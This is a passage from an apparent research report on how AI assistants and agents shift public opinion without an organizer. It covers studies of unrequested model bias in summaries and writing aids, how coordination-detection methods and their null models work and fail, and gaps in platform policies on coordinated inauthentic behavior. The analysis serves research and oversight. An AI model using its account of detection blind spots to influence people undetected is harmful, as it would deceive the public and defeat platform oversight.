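In all these experiments, someone chose the side and told the model to argue for it. The results show what an organizer could do with a captive audience. To assess agents without an organizer, we need to know whether a model's output changes what people think when nobody has asked it to persuade them.

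### Assistants with a lean nobody asked for

The closest test is a study of history summaries. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. The default prompt asked GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher and gave it no political slant. Two other versions of the GPT-4o summaries deliberately framed the events in a liberal or conservative way. All the summaries were factually accurate, so any lean came from emphasis and wording.

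Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Their answers were scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | n/a |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.11 more conservative |

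The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a slant. A difference of 0.1 is 2.5% of the scale's range, or 0.14 standard deviations. An effect of that size could have gone unnoticed in the study of Russian accounts.

The finding is somewhat fragile. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when Shu and colleagues looked at each group separately. The main experiment also covered only two events and one model, which is no longer current. Shu and colleagues measured the effect relative to Wikipedia articles, so it could partly reflect a lean in those articles. In a supplementary analysis, however, GPT-4o also tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way.

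*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also found that people's opinions shifted, compared with a control group, after spoken conversations with a language model that had no explicit instructions to persuade them. This happened even in a condition where the model was meant to be non-directive. In that condition, the effect was stronger among people who had disagreed with the model at the start.

Writing assistants can influence people without making an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society as a model suggested how to continue their sentences. Afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with a model that favored social media said it was good for society, while opinion was balanced among those who wrote without an opinionated model.

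A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. People's attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. Warning them about the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce the shift.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write alone search their memory for something to say, but people who write with an assistant spend more of their time judging and developing its suggestions. They may therefore never think of the arguments they would otherwise have made.

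The researchers in the co-writing experiments chose the assistant's lean, so the results show what effect a lean has when an assistant has one. The measurements of models' political stances described earlier suggest that many models do. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that even a difference in framing can be enough to influence people's decisions. In the study of 336 people, chatbots that framed US defense spending in terms of particular values changed how people set the budget.

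These studies come closest to influence without an organizer because they resemble the earlier case, in which thousands of assistants each help a different person but share one model's accidental bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* notes that a whole population's position could shift if large numbers of people use the same biased model.

The influence could also spread to people who never use the assistant. Someone whose view shifts while writing a comment posts it sincerely and under their own name, whereas a troll farm has to invent such people. But these experiments measured the effect on the person using the assistant, and someone who sees the comment in a feed would probably be influenced less.

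### The appearance of consensus

An apparent consensus misleads readers only if they respond to the number of voices and fail to notice that the voices are not independent.

There is some evidence that people fail to notice when several voices share one source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that several articles relying on one source convinced people about as well as several articles with separate sources. The problem is worse with AI because the connection between the voices is harder to see. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people discussed social issues with either one agent or several. The group of agents shifted opinions more, even though the content of the conversation was the same.

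People in that study knew they were talking to AI. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) examined groups working toward a shared description, in which people had to judge for themselves which partners were agents. The researchers varied the proportion of agents. People were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took for an AI, but this reluctance shrank when agents made up a large part of the group. They were also more willing to adopt wording close to the group's average. If agents are numerous enough to set that average, people who try to fit in will move toward the agents. Agreeing on a description is much less personal than agreeing on politics, though, so the effect could be weaker for political views.

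AI can also distort what people think others believe even when every writer is a real person. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked UK adults to write paragraphs on political issues both alone and with help from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing AI had been involved. On 100-point scales, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they had used AI. When more than one model produced a significant distortion on a scale, the distortions went in the same direction.

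The writers could have prevented this, but they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, although they said they disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. A warning about the distortion made no reliable difference. Röttger and colleagues cut the distortion of writers' stances by about half by having the model produce several drafts and choosing the one closest to the writer's own stance, but writers liked the results less. A company that wants people to use its assistant therefore has little reason to make this change.

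This distortion has no organizer and favors neither political side. It makes both supporters and opponents of the parking charge sound firmer in their views, so readers would think the town is more divided than it is. In a follow-up experiment, paragraphs written with AI also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more than paragraphs people wrote alone. The difference came from the paragraphs that had most distorted readers' impressions of the writer.

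### When opposing posts cancel out

Persuasion experiments usually measure the effect of showing people one side of an issue. Agents with separate operators will rarely all take the same side, so their effects will partly cancel out.

Suppose that agents write all the posts about the parking charge that a town's residents see. If every post were against the charge, the average reader would move one point against it, and if every post were in favor, the reader would move one point the other way. Now let 60% of the agents write against the charge and 40% in favor, and suppose that each side's effect is proportional to its share of the posts. The net shift is

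$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.2$$

points against the charge. An organizer who controlled all the agents could have had the full point, so the lack of an organizer costs four fifths of the effect. In the earlier example in which a shared lean produced 56% of posts on one side, the net shift would be only 0.12 points.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What changes | Calculation | Net shift |
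|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 | 0.2 |
| The platform promotes popular posts, so 90% of what people see is against the charge | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 | 0.8 |
| The smaller side's posts are half again as persuasive | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 | 0 |

The third case is plausible because an argument readers have not heard may affect them more than one they have seen all week.

Averages can also hide a change. If 60% of residents see only posts against the charge and 40% see only posts in favor, the average shift is still 0.2 points, and a poll of the whole town would show almost no effect. But the two groups have each moved one point in opposite directions, so they are two points further apart than before.

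Opposing messages cancel out least where people don't see competing posts. Someone who asks an assistant for a history summary usually reads one answer, and if most assistants lean the same way, asking another won't correct the bias. A modest lean in private answers could therefore have more effect than a much louder public argument between agents.

### What limits the total

Attention is probably the main limit on how much unorganized output changes what people think. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, so a mediocre message that millions see can matter more than a brilliant one that hardly anyone sees. Participants in their study talked about politics for a median of 14 minutes because they were paid to, and few people would give a stranger's account that much time.

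As a rough calculation, suppose that one adult in ten reads a summary that moves them by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, about the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries. Suppose also that 14% of the shift remains months later, the same share of AI's effect that remained in the 2026 follow-up. Average opinion among all adults would then have moved by 2.5 × 0.1 × 0.14, or 0.035 points, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

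The calculation assumes that a person reads one answer, but many people consult an assistant every day. If each answer renews the effect before it fades, the total could be much larger. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with a biased AI system became more biased themselves. It is still unknown whether small political effects build up in the same way. People might instead get used to an assistant's slant and stop responding to it.

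The effect of AI text also depends on what it replaces. A person who reads a slightly slanted summary might otherwise have read a balanced encyclopedia article, a much more partisan website or nothing at all. Such summaries could therefore pull some readers away from more extreme material.

Ranking systems determine which posts get attention. They can make a small majority look overwhelming, as in the table above, but they can also waste an agent's posts by showing them to people who already agree. Reach also depends on other users. By election day in 2016, 75% to 80% of people's exposure to posts from foreign campaigns came through reposts, mostly by ordinary accounts they followed. Agents would reach few people if nobody wanted to repost them, however much they wrote.

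Distrust of political opponents seems to limit AI's persuasiveness more than distrust of AI does. The 2026 persuasion study cites an experiment in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a view that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favored the other party.

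In the co-writing experiments, by contrast, warnings didn't help. People in a debate know that someone is trying to change their minds and can resist, while people who accept a suggested phrase may not notice any attempt to persuade them. The ChatGPT warning also named a political side. Readers of posts from thousands of separate agents would rarely get such a warning, because there is no sponsor to expose and even the operators may not know which way their agents lean.

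## What methods for detecting coordination measure and assume

Outsiders can rarely see whether a group of accounts has an organizer, so platforms and researchers look for signs of one in the accounts' behavior. Most methods compare accounts in pairs and treat unusual similarity as evidence that they are working together. This makes sense for a troll farm whose employees paste the same text into several accounts, but agents that share a model or a news feed can be just as similar without working together.

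### From shared posts to clusters of accounts

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure that many later studies have followed. An investigator starts with a guess about what would look suspicious, such as accounts that re-share the same posts or use the same hashtags in the same order, and leaves out accounts with too little activity to judge. For re-shared posts, the procedure then has five steps:

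1. Record which accounts re-shared which posts. Let $c_{aj}$ be the number of times account $a$ re-shared post $j$.
2. Give rare posts more weight, since it means little if two accounts both re-share a celebrity's post. The usual weighting is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which comes from research on search engines.
3. Score each pair of accounts from 0 (no posts in common) to 1 (the same posts in the same proportions), using a measure called cosine similarity.
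4. Keep only the pairs with the highest scores, and draw a link between the two accounts in each.
5. Find clusters. The simplest way is to group all the accounts that a chain of links connects.

The formulas for steps 2 and 3 vary slightly between studies. In the version that Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) use in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, $N$ is the number of accounts in the data and $n_j$ is the number that re-shared post $j$. The weighted count for account $a$ and post $j$ is

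$$x_{aj} = c_{aj}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

and the similarity of accounts $a$ and $b$ is

$$s_{ab} = \frac{\sum_j x_{aj}\,x_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{aj}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j x_{bj}^2}}$$

Suppose two of 1,000 accounts each re-share ten posts, and four of those posts are the same. If all the posts are equally popular, the similarity between the two accounts is 0.4. If only five accounts re-share each of the four matching posts and 500 re-share each of the others, the similarity rises to 0.94. If those two counts are swapped, it falls to 0.03.

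Pacheco and colleagues applied the procedure to 11,669 Twitter accounts in a dataset about the White Helmets, the Syrian rescue organization, and kept the top 0.5% of links. Two groups stood out, one re-sharing posts supporting the organization and the other re-sharing attacks on it.

A percentage cutoff like this always leaves some links, even if every account acted independently. Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers typically choose cutoffs arbitrarily, and that a cutoff suited to one dataset may not suit another.

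### What an unlikely overlap shows

Pacheco and colleagues assume that authentic users are fairly independent of one another, and treat a "surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) describes the same assumption as the core of coordination detection. These methods therefore detect statistical dependence, and an organizer is only one possible explanation for it. Pacheco and colleagues say that their method doesn't show the intent or the mechanism behind a cluster, but readers who see the word "coordinated" will probably infer an organizer anyway.

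Take the two accounts with four posts in common, and suppose that each chose its ten posts independently and at random from 1,000. The expected number in common is

$$10 \times \frac{10}{1000} = 0.1$$

and the chance of four or more is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{10} \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{990}{10-k}}{\binom{1000}{10}} \approx 0.000001$$

or about one in a million. That looks like strong evidence against independence, though less so if an investigator found the pair by searching a large population. Among 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, so roughly 50 of them would have an overlap this large by chance.

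Now suppose both accounts saw the same feed of 25 posts and chose their ten from those. If they chose independently, they would share 10 × 10/25 = 4 posts on average, and the chance of sharing four or more would be 66%. The accounts did the same things as before, but their overlap is now what independent choice predicts.

Suppose a campaign were certain to leave exactly four posts in common. That overlap would be about a million times as likely under the campaign as under independent choice from 1,000 posts. But it would be only about three times as likely as under independent choice from the shared feed, which has a 32% chance of producing exactly four posts in common. Both ratios would be lower for a campaign less certain to produce that overlap.

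### Disagreement over the null model

The answer in the example depends on the choice of null model. Mannocci and colleagues criticize the field for lacking well-defined null models and a formal, statistically grounded definition of coordination. They also found that spontaneous, harmless coordination among authentic users is "completely unstudied". Researchers therefore know little about how similarly people behave when nobody is organizing them, which is what a null model has to estimate.

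Pacheco and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that random shuffling could provide a null model, and two of them later developed one with Silva and colleagues. The idea is to list every action as an account and an item, such as a hashtag, and then shuffle the items. Each account stays as active as it was and each item stays as popular, but any connection between particular accounts and items disappears. Comparing a pair's real similarity with the shuffled results gives a p-value, the chance of a similarity at least that high under the null model. (In practice, the team approximated the shuffling with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels.)

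Similarity under the null model depended heavily on how active the accounts were. In data on a Cuban campaign, the typical hashtag similarity of two equally active accounts under that model rose from about 0.2 when each had used hashtags ten times to above 0.9 when each had used them 500 times. A fixed cutoff would treat two real pairs the same because both had a similarity of about 0.74, but the chance of a score that high under the null model was under 1% for the less active pair and over 90% for the more active pair.

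This null model doesn't account for topics, communities or timing, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge. Two accounts that read the same small feed could therefore get a very low p-value.

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tests whether accounts that acted on the same item did so unusually close together in time. It uses data from 26 known campaigns, with ordinary accounts for comparison. Each of its four null models keeps some features of the real timing and randomizes the rest. The paper then uses the strength of the signal and the number of accounts to calculate whether a practical algorithm should easily detect the campaign. Each case in the table is a set of actions from one campaign, such as all its hashtag use.

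| What the null model keeps | Cases where detection should be easy |
|---|---|
| The period in which any account took that kind of action | 84% |
| The period in which each account was active | 81% |
| The dates of each account's actions and its usual hours | 54% |
| The times at which all accounts acted on the item | 36% |

Under the last null model, accounts that re-share a viral post at the same time are not suspicious if many others were re-sharing it then too. The 36% is partly due to the data, which included only a sample of ordinary accounts and many posts and links with just two users. If those two users are the only evidence of when an item was popular, their timing cannot look unusual.

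Still, the null models in the table that left more to chance described ordinary accounts better but also explained away more of the actual campaigns. Investigators of AI agents face the same dilemma. If they ignore a common schedule, such as the heartbeat on Moltbook, they will mistake it for coordination, but if they allow for it, they may miss an organizer whose agents run on the same schedule.

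Finding a tight cluster doesn't show that its accounts belong to a campaign, either. Under the null model that keeps each account's usual hours, the theory predicted that no test could detect the campaign in 51 cases. A search still found a statistically significant cluster in 47 of them, but only 15 of those clusters contained clearly more campaign accounts than a random group of the same size. When Iannucci and colleagues combined all kinds of action, campaign accounts typically made up 4% to 22% of the groups their main algorithm returned, depending on the null model. The rest were ordinary users, and the groups were more closely synchronized than the campaigns themselves.

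### Unorganized accounts that look like a campaign

Suppose that 10,000 accounts in a city each re-share ten posts. Of these accounts, 9,500 choose independently from 1,000 posts. The other 500 are agents, each with a different operator, but they all read the same local news page and choose from the same 25 posts. About 4.9 million pairs of accounts will have at least one post in common. If an investigator links these pairs and keeps the strongest 0.5% of the links, every remaining link will connect two agents. The last step will then group about 500 accounts into a single tight cluster, and the procedure, working as designed, will have identified a campaign that doesn't exist.

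Pacheco and colleagues searched the tweets from one day in October 2018 for accounts that had used identical sequences of hashtags. The 404 accounts in the largest cluster had all posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf when someone died from gun violence. The app's makers presumably intended the joint effect, so this cluster had an organizer. But the users didn't need to know about one another, and an app with an accidental slant would have produced the same cluster without an organizer. Pacheco and colleagues also warn that share buttons on news websites can cause false alarms, because everyone who clicks one posts the same text.

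A comparison with ordinary users can prevent some of these errors. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used Twitter's archive of exposed campaigns and reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) checked this claim by adding a control group of ordinary users who had discussed the same topics in the same period. For each pair of states, it tested whether the campaign accounts interacted more, or behaved more alike, than the corresponding ordinary users did.

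None of the connections between states was statistically significant. For example, accounts from the Egyptian and Emirati campaigns seemed connected to those from Qatar, but the p-value was 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. Ordinary users who talked about the same topics had similar connections, so shared topics could explain the apparent cooperation.

Lee's *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (2025), the university's own account of the work, quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that the analysis "demonstrates that no country or state is coordinating with other states". The study doesn't support so strong a claim. It shows only that the earlier evidence could not distinguish cooperation between states from posting about the same topic. The test compares whole groups of accounts, so it could miss a handful that cooperate, and the Qatari data included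 only 29 campaign accounts. The researchers also chose the control users by hashtag, which Pantè and colleagues say can make the comparison too broad or too narrow.

This kind of control group would help only partly with agents. It accounts for a topic that everyone is discussing, but people who discuss the parking charge don't all write with the same model, so agents that share a model would still stand out from them.

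TikTok provides the most detailed example of both good and misleading signals. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard procedure to 1.35 million videos that 362,000 users posted before the 2024 US presidential election. Some of the resulting clusters are convincing evidence of coordination. In one from August, 68 accounts used identical hashtag sequences, had usernames beginning with the same candidate's name, and put the same watermark on their videos.

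Other signals mostly picked up ordinary behavior. Some users wrote similar comments mainly because they were commenting on the same trending videos. A cluster of users who posted video replies to the same people were partisans defending their candidates, with no common timing or repeated message. Duets and stitches, which build on someone else's video, produced no suspicious clusters.

The researchers told these cases apart by checking the accounts for other signs, such as similar usernames, copied profile pictures and duplicated videos. This is sensible, but some of these signs can have a shared cause other than coordination. In a September cluster, 21 of 68 usernames consisted of the word "user" and a long number. The researchers took this as a hint of automation, but TikTok may just give such names to people who don't choose one. A popular agent program could likewise give thousands of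 unrelated accounts similar names, pictures and voices.

One of the clusters is hard to classify even with this extra evidence. Its accounts asked for donations to families in Gaza, using identical hashtags and descriptions but mostly different PayPal links. Luceri and colleagues suspect inauthentic coordination, and some of the accounts reused the same links or swapped usernames. But separate people who copied an appeal that seemed to work would also have posted identical text with different links. One operator may have run some of the accounts while other people imitated them, as may have happened with the websites in Veles.

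### Joint effects that no pair of accounts reveals

The opposite error is to miss a joint effect because no two accounts look unusually alike. This happens even with organized campaigns, partly because researchers set strict cutoffs to avoid accusing innocent users. A 2023 study by Luceri and colleagues applied cutoffs from earlier work to known campaigns from six countries. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average AUCs for five kinds of behavior ranged from 0.47 to 0.61. Adjusting the cutoffs to fit the known answers raised the range to 0.52 to 0.72, and a different method that combined all five behaviors reached 0.84.

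Silva and colleagues also had mixed results. Only about half of the roughly 9,800 campaign accounts in their data had enough activity for the method to assess. For those accounts, the best version's AUC averaged 0.75 but ranged from nearly 1 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the method tended to rate ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's own.

Even these figures may overstate how well the methods would detect undiscovered campaigns. Iannucci and colleagues found that the simplest timing models were best at recovering known campaigns, and suggest that this may reflect how the platforms originally caught them.

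The problem is more basic when agents have no organizer, because a small dependence between two accounts can have a large effect on a crowd. Suppose that two agents each take a side on 100 local issues, with an even chance of either side. If they are independent, they will agree on 50 issues on average. A correlation of 0.05 raises this to 52.5, but chance alone typically moves the number by about five in either direction, so nobody could tell from this pair that the agents were correlated. Yet in the earlier parking example, the same correlation made it common for one side to dominate a day.

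This kind of test can fail to detect a constant lean. If each agent independently supports the parking charge in 60% of its posts, two posts by different agents will take the same side 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A null model that preserves the popularity of each item, as the shuffling method does, keeps the 60% share of posts that support the charge, so it also predicts 52%. However many agents there are, they are no more alike than the model predicts, because its baseline already includes their lean.

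Agents can also add to the same pressure without having any items in common. If attacks like the one on the matplotlib maintainer were each aimed at a different person, a search for shared targets or links would find no connection between them.

Adding up the evidence from all pairs can reveal a weak dependence that no single pair shows. Iannucci and colleagues turn each pair's p-value into a score, $-\ln p - 1$, which averages zero if the accounts are independent. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ accounts form a group whose pairs have an average score of $\mu$. The total over all pairs starts to reveal that such a group exists when

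$$\mu > \frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}$$

With 10,000 accounts, the test can detect a group of 200 if its average score is at least about 0.36. For a group of 1,000, the average only has to be about 0.014, which is about 25 times weaker.

This is encouraging for the study of large crowds of agents, but the formula assumes that the null model is right about ordinary accounts, and a tiny error repeated over 50 million pairs could look like a real group. A high total also doesn't show which accounts are responsible or why they are alike. The formula can't detect a lean that the null model already treats as ordinary.

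### What other methods could reveal

#### Controls matched on model and feed

An investigator who suspects that a group of agents has an organizer could compare it with agents that have the same model, the same feed and similar personas, but no instruction to campaign. The simulated campaign lacked such a comparison group. If the suspected agents are no more alike than the comparison agents, their similarity is not evidence of an organizer.

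An investigator could also use matched controls to measure the shared causes, by changing only the model, then only the feed, and seeing how the similarity and slant of the posts change. When influence has no organizer, this would be more useful than a p-value, because the investigator wants to find the shared cause.

Outsiders seldom know which model an account runs on or what its feed contained. Investigators can also match their comparison agents to the suspects too closely. If someone adds a political sentence to an instruction file that thousands of agents download, comparison agents that download the same file will behave like the suspects, and investigators may conclude that there is no campaign. A match shows that the shared cause is enough to explain the resemblance, but investigators still have to find out whether anyone designed that cause to move opinion.

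#### The slant of a whole platform

Researchers can measure whether a platform's content as a whole is converging, instead of comparing accounts. Mannocci and colleagues describe a study that did this for hashtags with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if all hashtags are equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all use. If one of ten hashtags has 91 uses and the other nine have one each, it is 0.81. But a storm or a football final will also raise the coefficient, and it doesn't show which side of an argument is gaining.

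Measuring slant requires classifying posts by the side they take. Let $t_i$ be +1 if post $i$ supports the parking charge and −1 if it opposes it, and let $v_i$ be the number of times people viewed it. The average slant of what people saw is then

$$S = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,t_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

Suppose agents' posts get 40% of all views, and 70% of those views go to posts against the charge. Views of people's own posts split evenly. Posts against the charge then get 58% of all views, and $S$ is −0.16. Without the agents' posts, $S$ would be zero. Comparing the two values would measure a shift in what people see whether or not the agents had an organizer, and would detect the constant lean that pairwise methods miss.

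The right baseline is hard to find. If most residents oppose the charge, a feed that is mostly against it is not distorted, so 58% means little without a survey of residents or a record of what they posted before the agents arrived. Some people may also have changed what they write because of the agents, so removing the agents' posts would understate the agents' effect. The calculation also needs view counts and a way to tell agents' posts from people's. Platforms have the view counts, but Silva and colleagues complain that most are so secretive that researchers struggle to get data even on known campaigns.

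#### Provenance marks

A provenance mark is information in or attached to a text, image or recording that shows where it came from. One kind is a statistical pattern in the wording of a model's output. If such marks identified the model, a platform could learn that, say, 70% of the posts against the parking charge came from the same model, which would be direct evidence of a possible shared cause.

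Researchers can sometimes work out the source without a mark. In the August cluster on TikTok, Luceri and colleagues found synthetic voices in over a third of the videos. They sorted the recordings by sound into nine groups, each with one type of voice, and concluded that the accounts were using a variety of AI tools, probably to make their activity harder to detect.

Neither a mark nor a writing style shows who chose the message. A post that a resident wrote and an assistant polished might carry the same mark as one that an agent wrote by itself. Some AI text would also be unmarked, since people edit what assistants write and no company controls how everyone uses a freely available model. Counting marked posts would therefore give a minimum for the amount of AI text, but it would be a poor guide to how much of that text came from agents.

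#### Identifying agents and their operators

Platforms could require each agent's account to declare that it is an agent and to carry a code for its operator. The code matters because one operator can run many agents. On Moltbook, according to Li, one human account could control hundreds of agents, and the platform could not detect or prevent this.

Operator codes would help show whether the same person runs a group of agents, which similarity scores can't establish. If 10,000 agents that favor one side all have the same code, someone is probably running them together. If they have 10,000 different codes, a single operator is unlikely, provided that one person can't easily obtain thousands of codes. Separate operators could still have agreed on a goal elsewhere, or the developer of their model could have chosen its lean. Outsiders who don't know anyone's intentions could make about their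 best case for influence without an organizer if they found many different codes, marks from a single model, and a measured shift in what people saw.

Identification can also harm people who have good reasons to hide. Mannocci and colleagues point out that participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities to avoid government surveillance, and that tools for detecting coordination can help silence minorities. A code that shows whether two agents have the same operator, without naming the operator, would reveal much less about such people and still allow the comparison.

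## Platform rules and laws that depend on coordination or intent

If a platform found 10,000 agents with 10,000 operators, all running on the same model and measurably affecting what people see, most rules against influence operations would not allow it to act. François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, compared the policies of Facebook, Twitter and Google and found that all three focus on deception by organized actors. The companies developed these policies in response to the Internet Research Agency's campaign, so they fit troll farms best.

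### The definitions, clause by clause

If 10,000 residents of a city each run one agent, and most of the agents write against the parking charge because their model has an accidental bias, none of the main definitions covers them.

| Definition | Key wording | What the residents' agents lack |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2018 | Pages or people "working together to mislead others" | Working together |
| Meta, 2019 | Accounts "working in concert", with fake accounts central | Working in concert, and often fake accounts too |
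| Meta, November 2026 | A network "controlled by the same individual or individuals", with the goal of deceiving | A common controller and the goal |
| TikTok, September 2025 | Networks of accounts that "work together to mislead" and try to influence discussion strategically | Working together and a strategy |
| EU, foreign information manipulation and interference | Manipulative activity "conducted in an intentional and coordinated manner" | Intention and coordination |

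Mannocci and colleagues quote Meta's first two definitions, from when the company was called Facebook. The second is harder to meet because it requires fake accounts to be central to the operation, and an agent that posts under its operator's real name is not obviously a fake account.

Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy treats coordinated inauthentic behavior as a particularly sophisticated form of inauthentic behavior, and any inauthentic behavior requires a network under common control. An earlier version also required strategic objectives and a primary aim of manipulating public debate. Meta has dropped both conditions, but the network must still aim to deceive users or Meta, or to evade enforcement. If some residents gave their agents false identities, Meta could act against those accounts individually, but not against the whole crowd as an operation.

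TikTok's definition comes from the guidelines reproduced in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). A new version of the guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026. The definition is probably unchanged, because the changes listed in ConductAtlas' *Coordinated inauthentic behavior and influence operations prohibition*, an automated summary, concern regulated goods.

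*How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* (Pegum, 2024) explains that TikTok looks for three things: coordination, deception and an attempt to manipulate public debate. The residents' agents lack at least the first and third. However, TikTok accepts technical similarities, such as using the same devices, as evidence of coordination. Agents that run on the same hosting service could share such similarities, so TikTok might mistake the residents for a coordinated network even though they don't meet its definition of one.

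The EU's diplomatic service defines foreign information manipulation and interference as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that could harm values, procedures and political processes, and that is intentional and coordinated. If the agents were foreign, their posts might fit the description of harm, but they would not meet the requirement of intention and coordination. The term guides EU policy but does not by itself make anything illegal.

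Some of these definitions could fail to cover even a real organizer, such as a developer who biased the model to defeat the parking charge. Meta's wording does not clearly cover such a developer, because it concerns control of a network of accounts, not control of the model behind them.

Deleting the clauses that fail would make the rules too broad. Without the requirements to work together and act strategically, TikTok's definition could cover anyone who misleads people while influencing a public discussion, including a resident who repeats a false rumor in good faith.

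### Joint action that the definitions already leave out

On 20 June 2020, Donald Trump held a campaign rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020), by the legal scholar evelyn douek, describes how a TikTok video by a grandmother in Iowa led many young people to reserve tickets in order to inflate the expected attendance. Participants deleted their videos after a day or two to help hide the plan, and told one another how to get phone numbers so they could register with false details. The Los Angeles Times' *Did TikTok teens and K-pop fans punk Trump's comeback rally?* (2020) reported that just under 6,200 people were in the 19,000-seat arena. It is debatable whether the TikTok campaign affected attendance.

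The participants shared a goal, worked together and deceived the rally's organizers, but Facebook's head of security said this would not have counted as coordinated inauthentic behavior. They did not use fake accounts, and they misled people outside the platform rather than its users. Most of the activity also took place on other platforms.

Facebook gave a similar answer about 14 large pages that claimed to be independent but posted the same articles from the Daily Wire, a conservative site, at the same time and with the same text. The company did not apply the label because the accounts were not fake, but it later said the pages had broken its rules on branded content.

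These cases show that coordination alone has never been enough to break the rule. If it were, the rule would catch ordinary election campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who calls organizing supporters' posts "a routine campaign practice". A platform also can't make an exception for good causes, because, as douek argues, people will never agree on which causes are good. Many people who enjoyed the Tulsa prank would have objected if conspiracy theorists had done the same to a Biden rally.

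In 2021, Facebook added a rule against "coordinated social harm", which covers networks of mostly authentic users who organize to break its other rules and cause harm. According to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021), the company immediately used it against Querdenken, a German network that opposed pandemic restrictions. The rule does not require fake accounts, but it does require users to organize, so it would not cover the residents' agents either.

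### Spam and automation limits

Platforms already do most of their enforcement without proving that anyone organized the activity. Pegum reports that TikTok removed over 70,000 accounts for covert influence between January and early December 2024. In the first half of that year, TikTok's automated systems blocked the creation of more than 700 million fake accounts.

TikTok's spam rules prohibit using automation to run many accounts or send repetitive content, and using bots or scripts to write fake comments. A resident with one agent, one account and varied posts about a local issue would break neither of the first two rules. The third is less clear, because the guidelines don't specify whether a comment is fake if a program wrote it but the operator agrees with it. TikTok also requires labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, but its definition of AI-generated content does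 not mention text.

Meta's *Inauthentic sharing* guideline reduces the reach of posts when seemingly unrelated accounts share the same content at high rates. Reducing reach harms a wrongly flagged account less than removal would. But the guideline concerns identical content, and language models can easily write a different text for every account.

A newer measure could apply to a single account with no network behind it. Southern (2026), in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*, reports that TikTok will test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine. TikTok would have to distinguish political spam from opinions that people used AI to write.

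Limits on repetitive behavior can also penalize sincere users. Post45's *Bots and Binaries* (2023) describes how YouTube removed millions of views from a new video by the K-pop group BTS in February 2020, as a precaution against bots. Fans had organized to break YouTube's 24-hour view record, and the removal affected their total. A platform could make the same mistake with volunteers who all share a petition the day before a vote, when it may be too late to appeal.

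### Systemic-risk duties in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from how their services work and how people use them. These include actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The platforms must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks, for example by changing how they rank posts.

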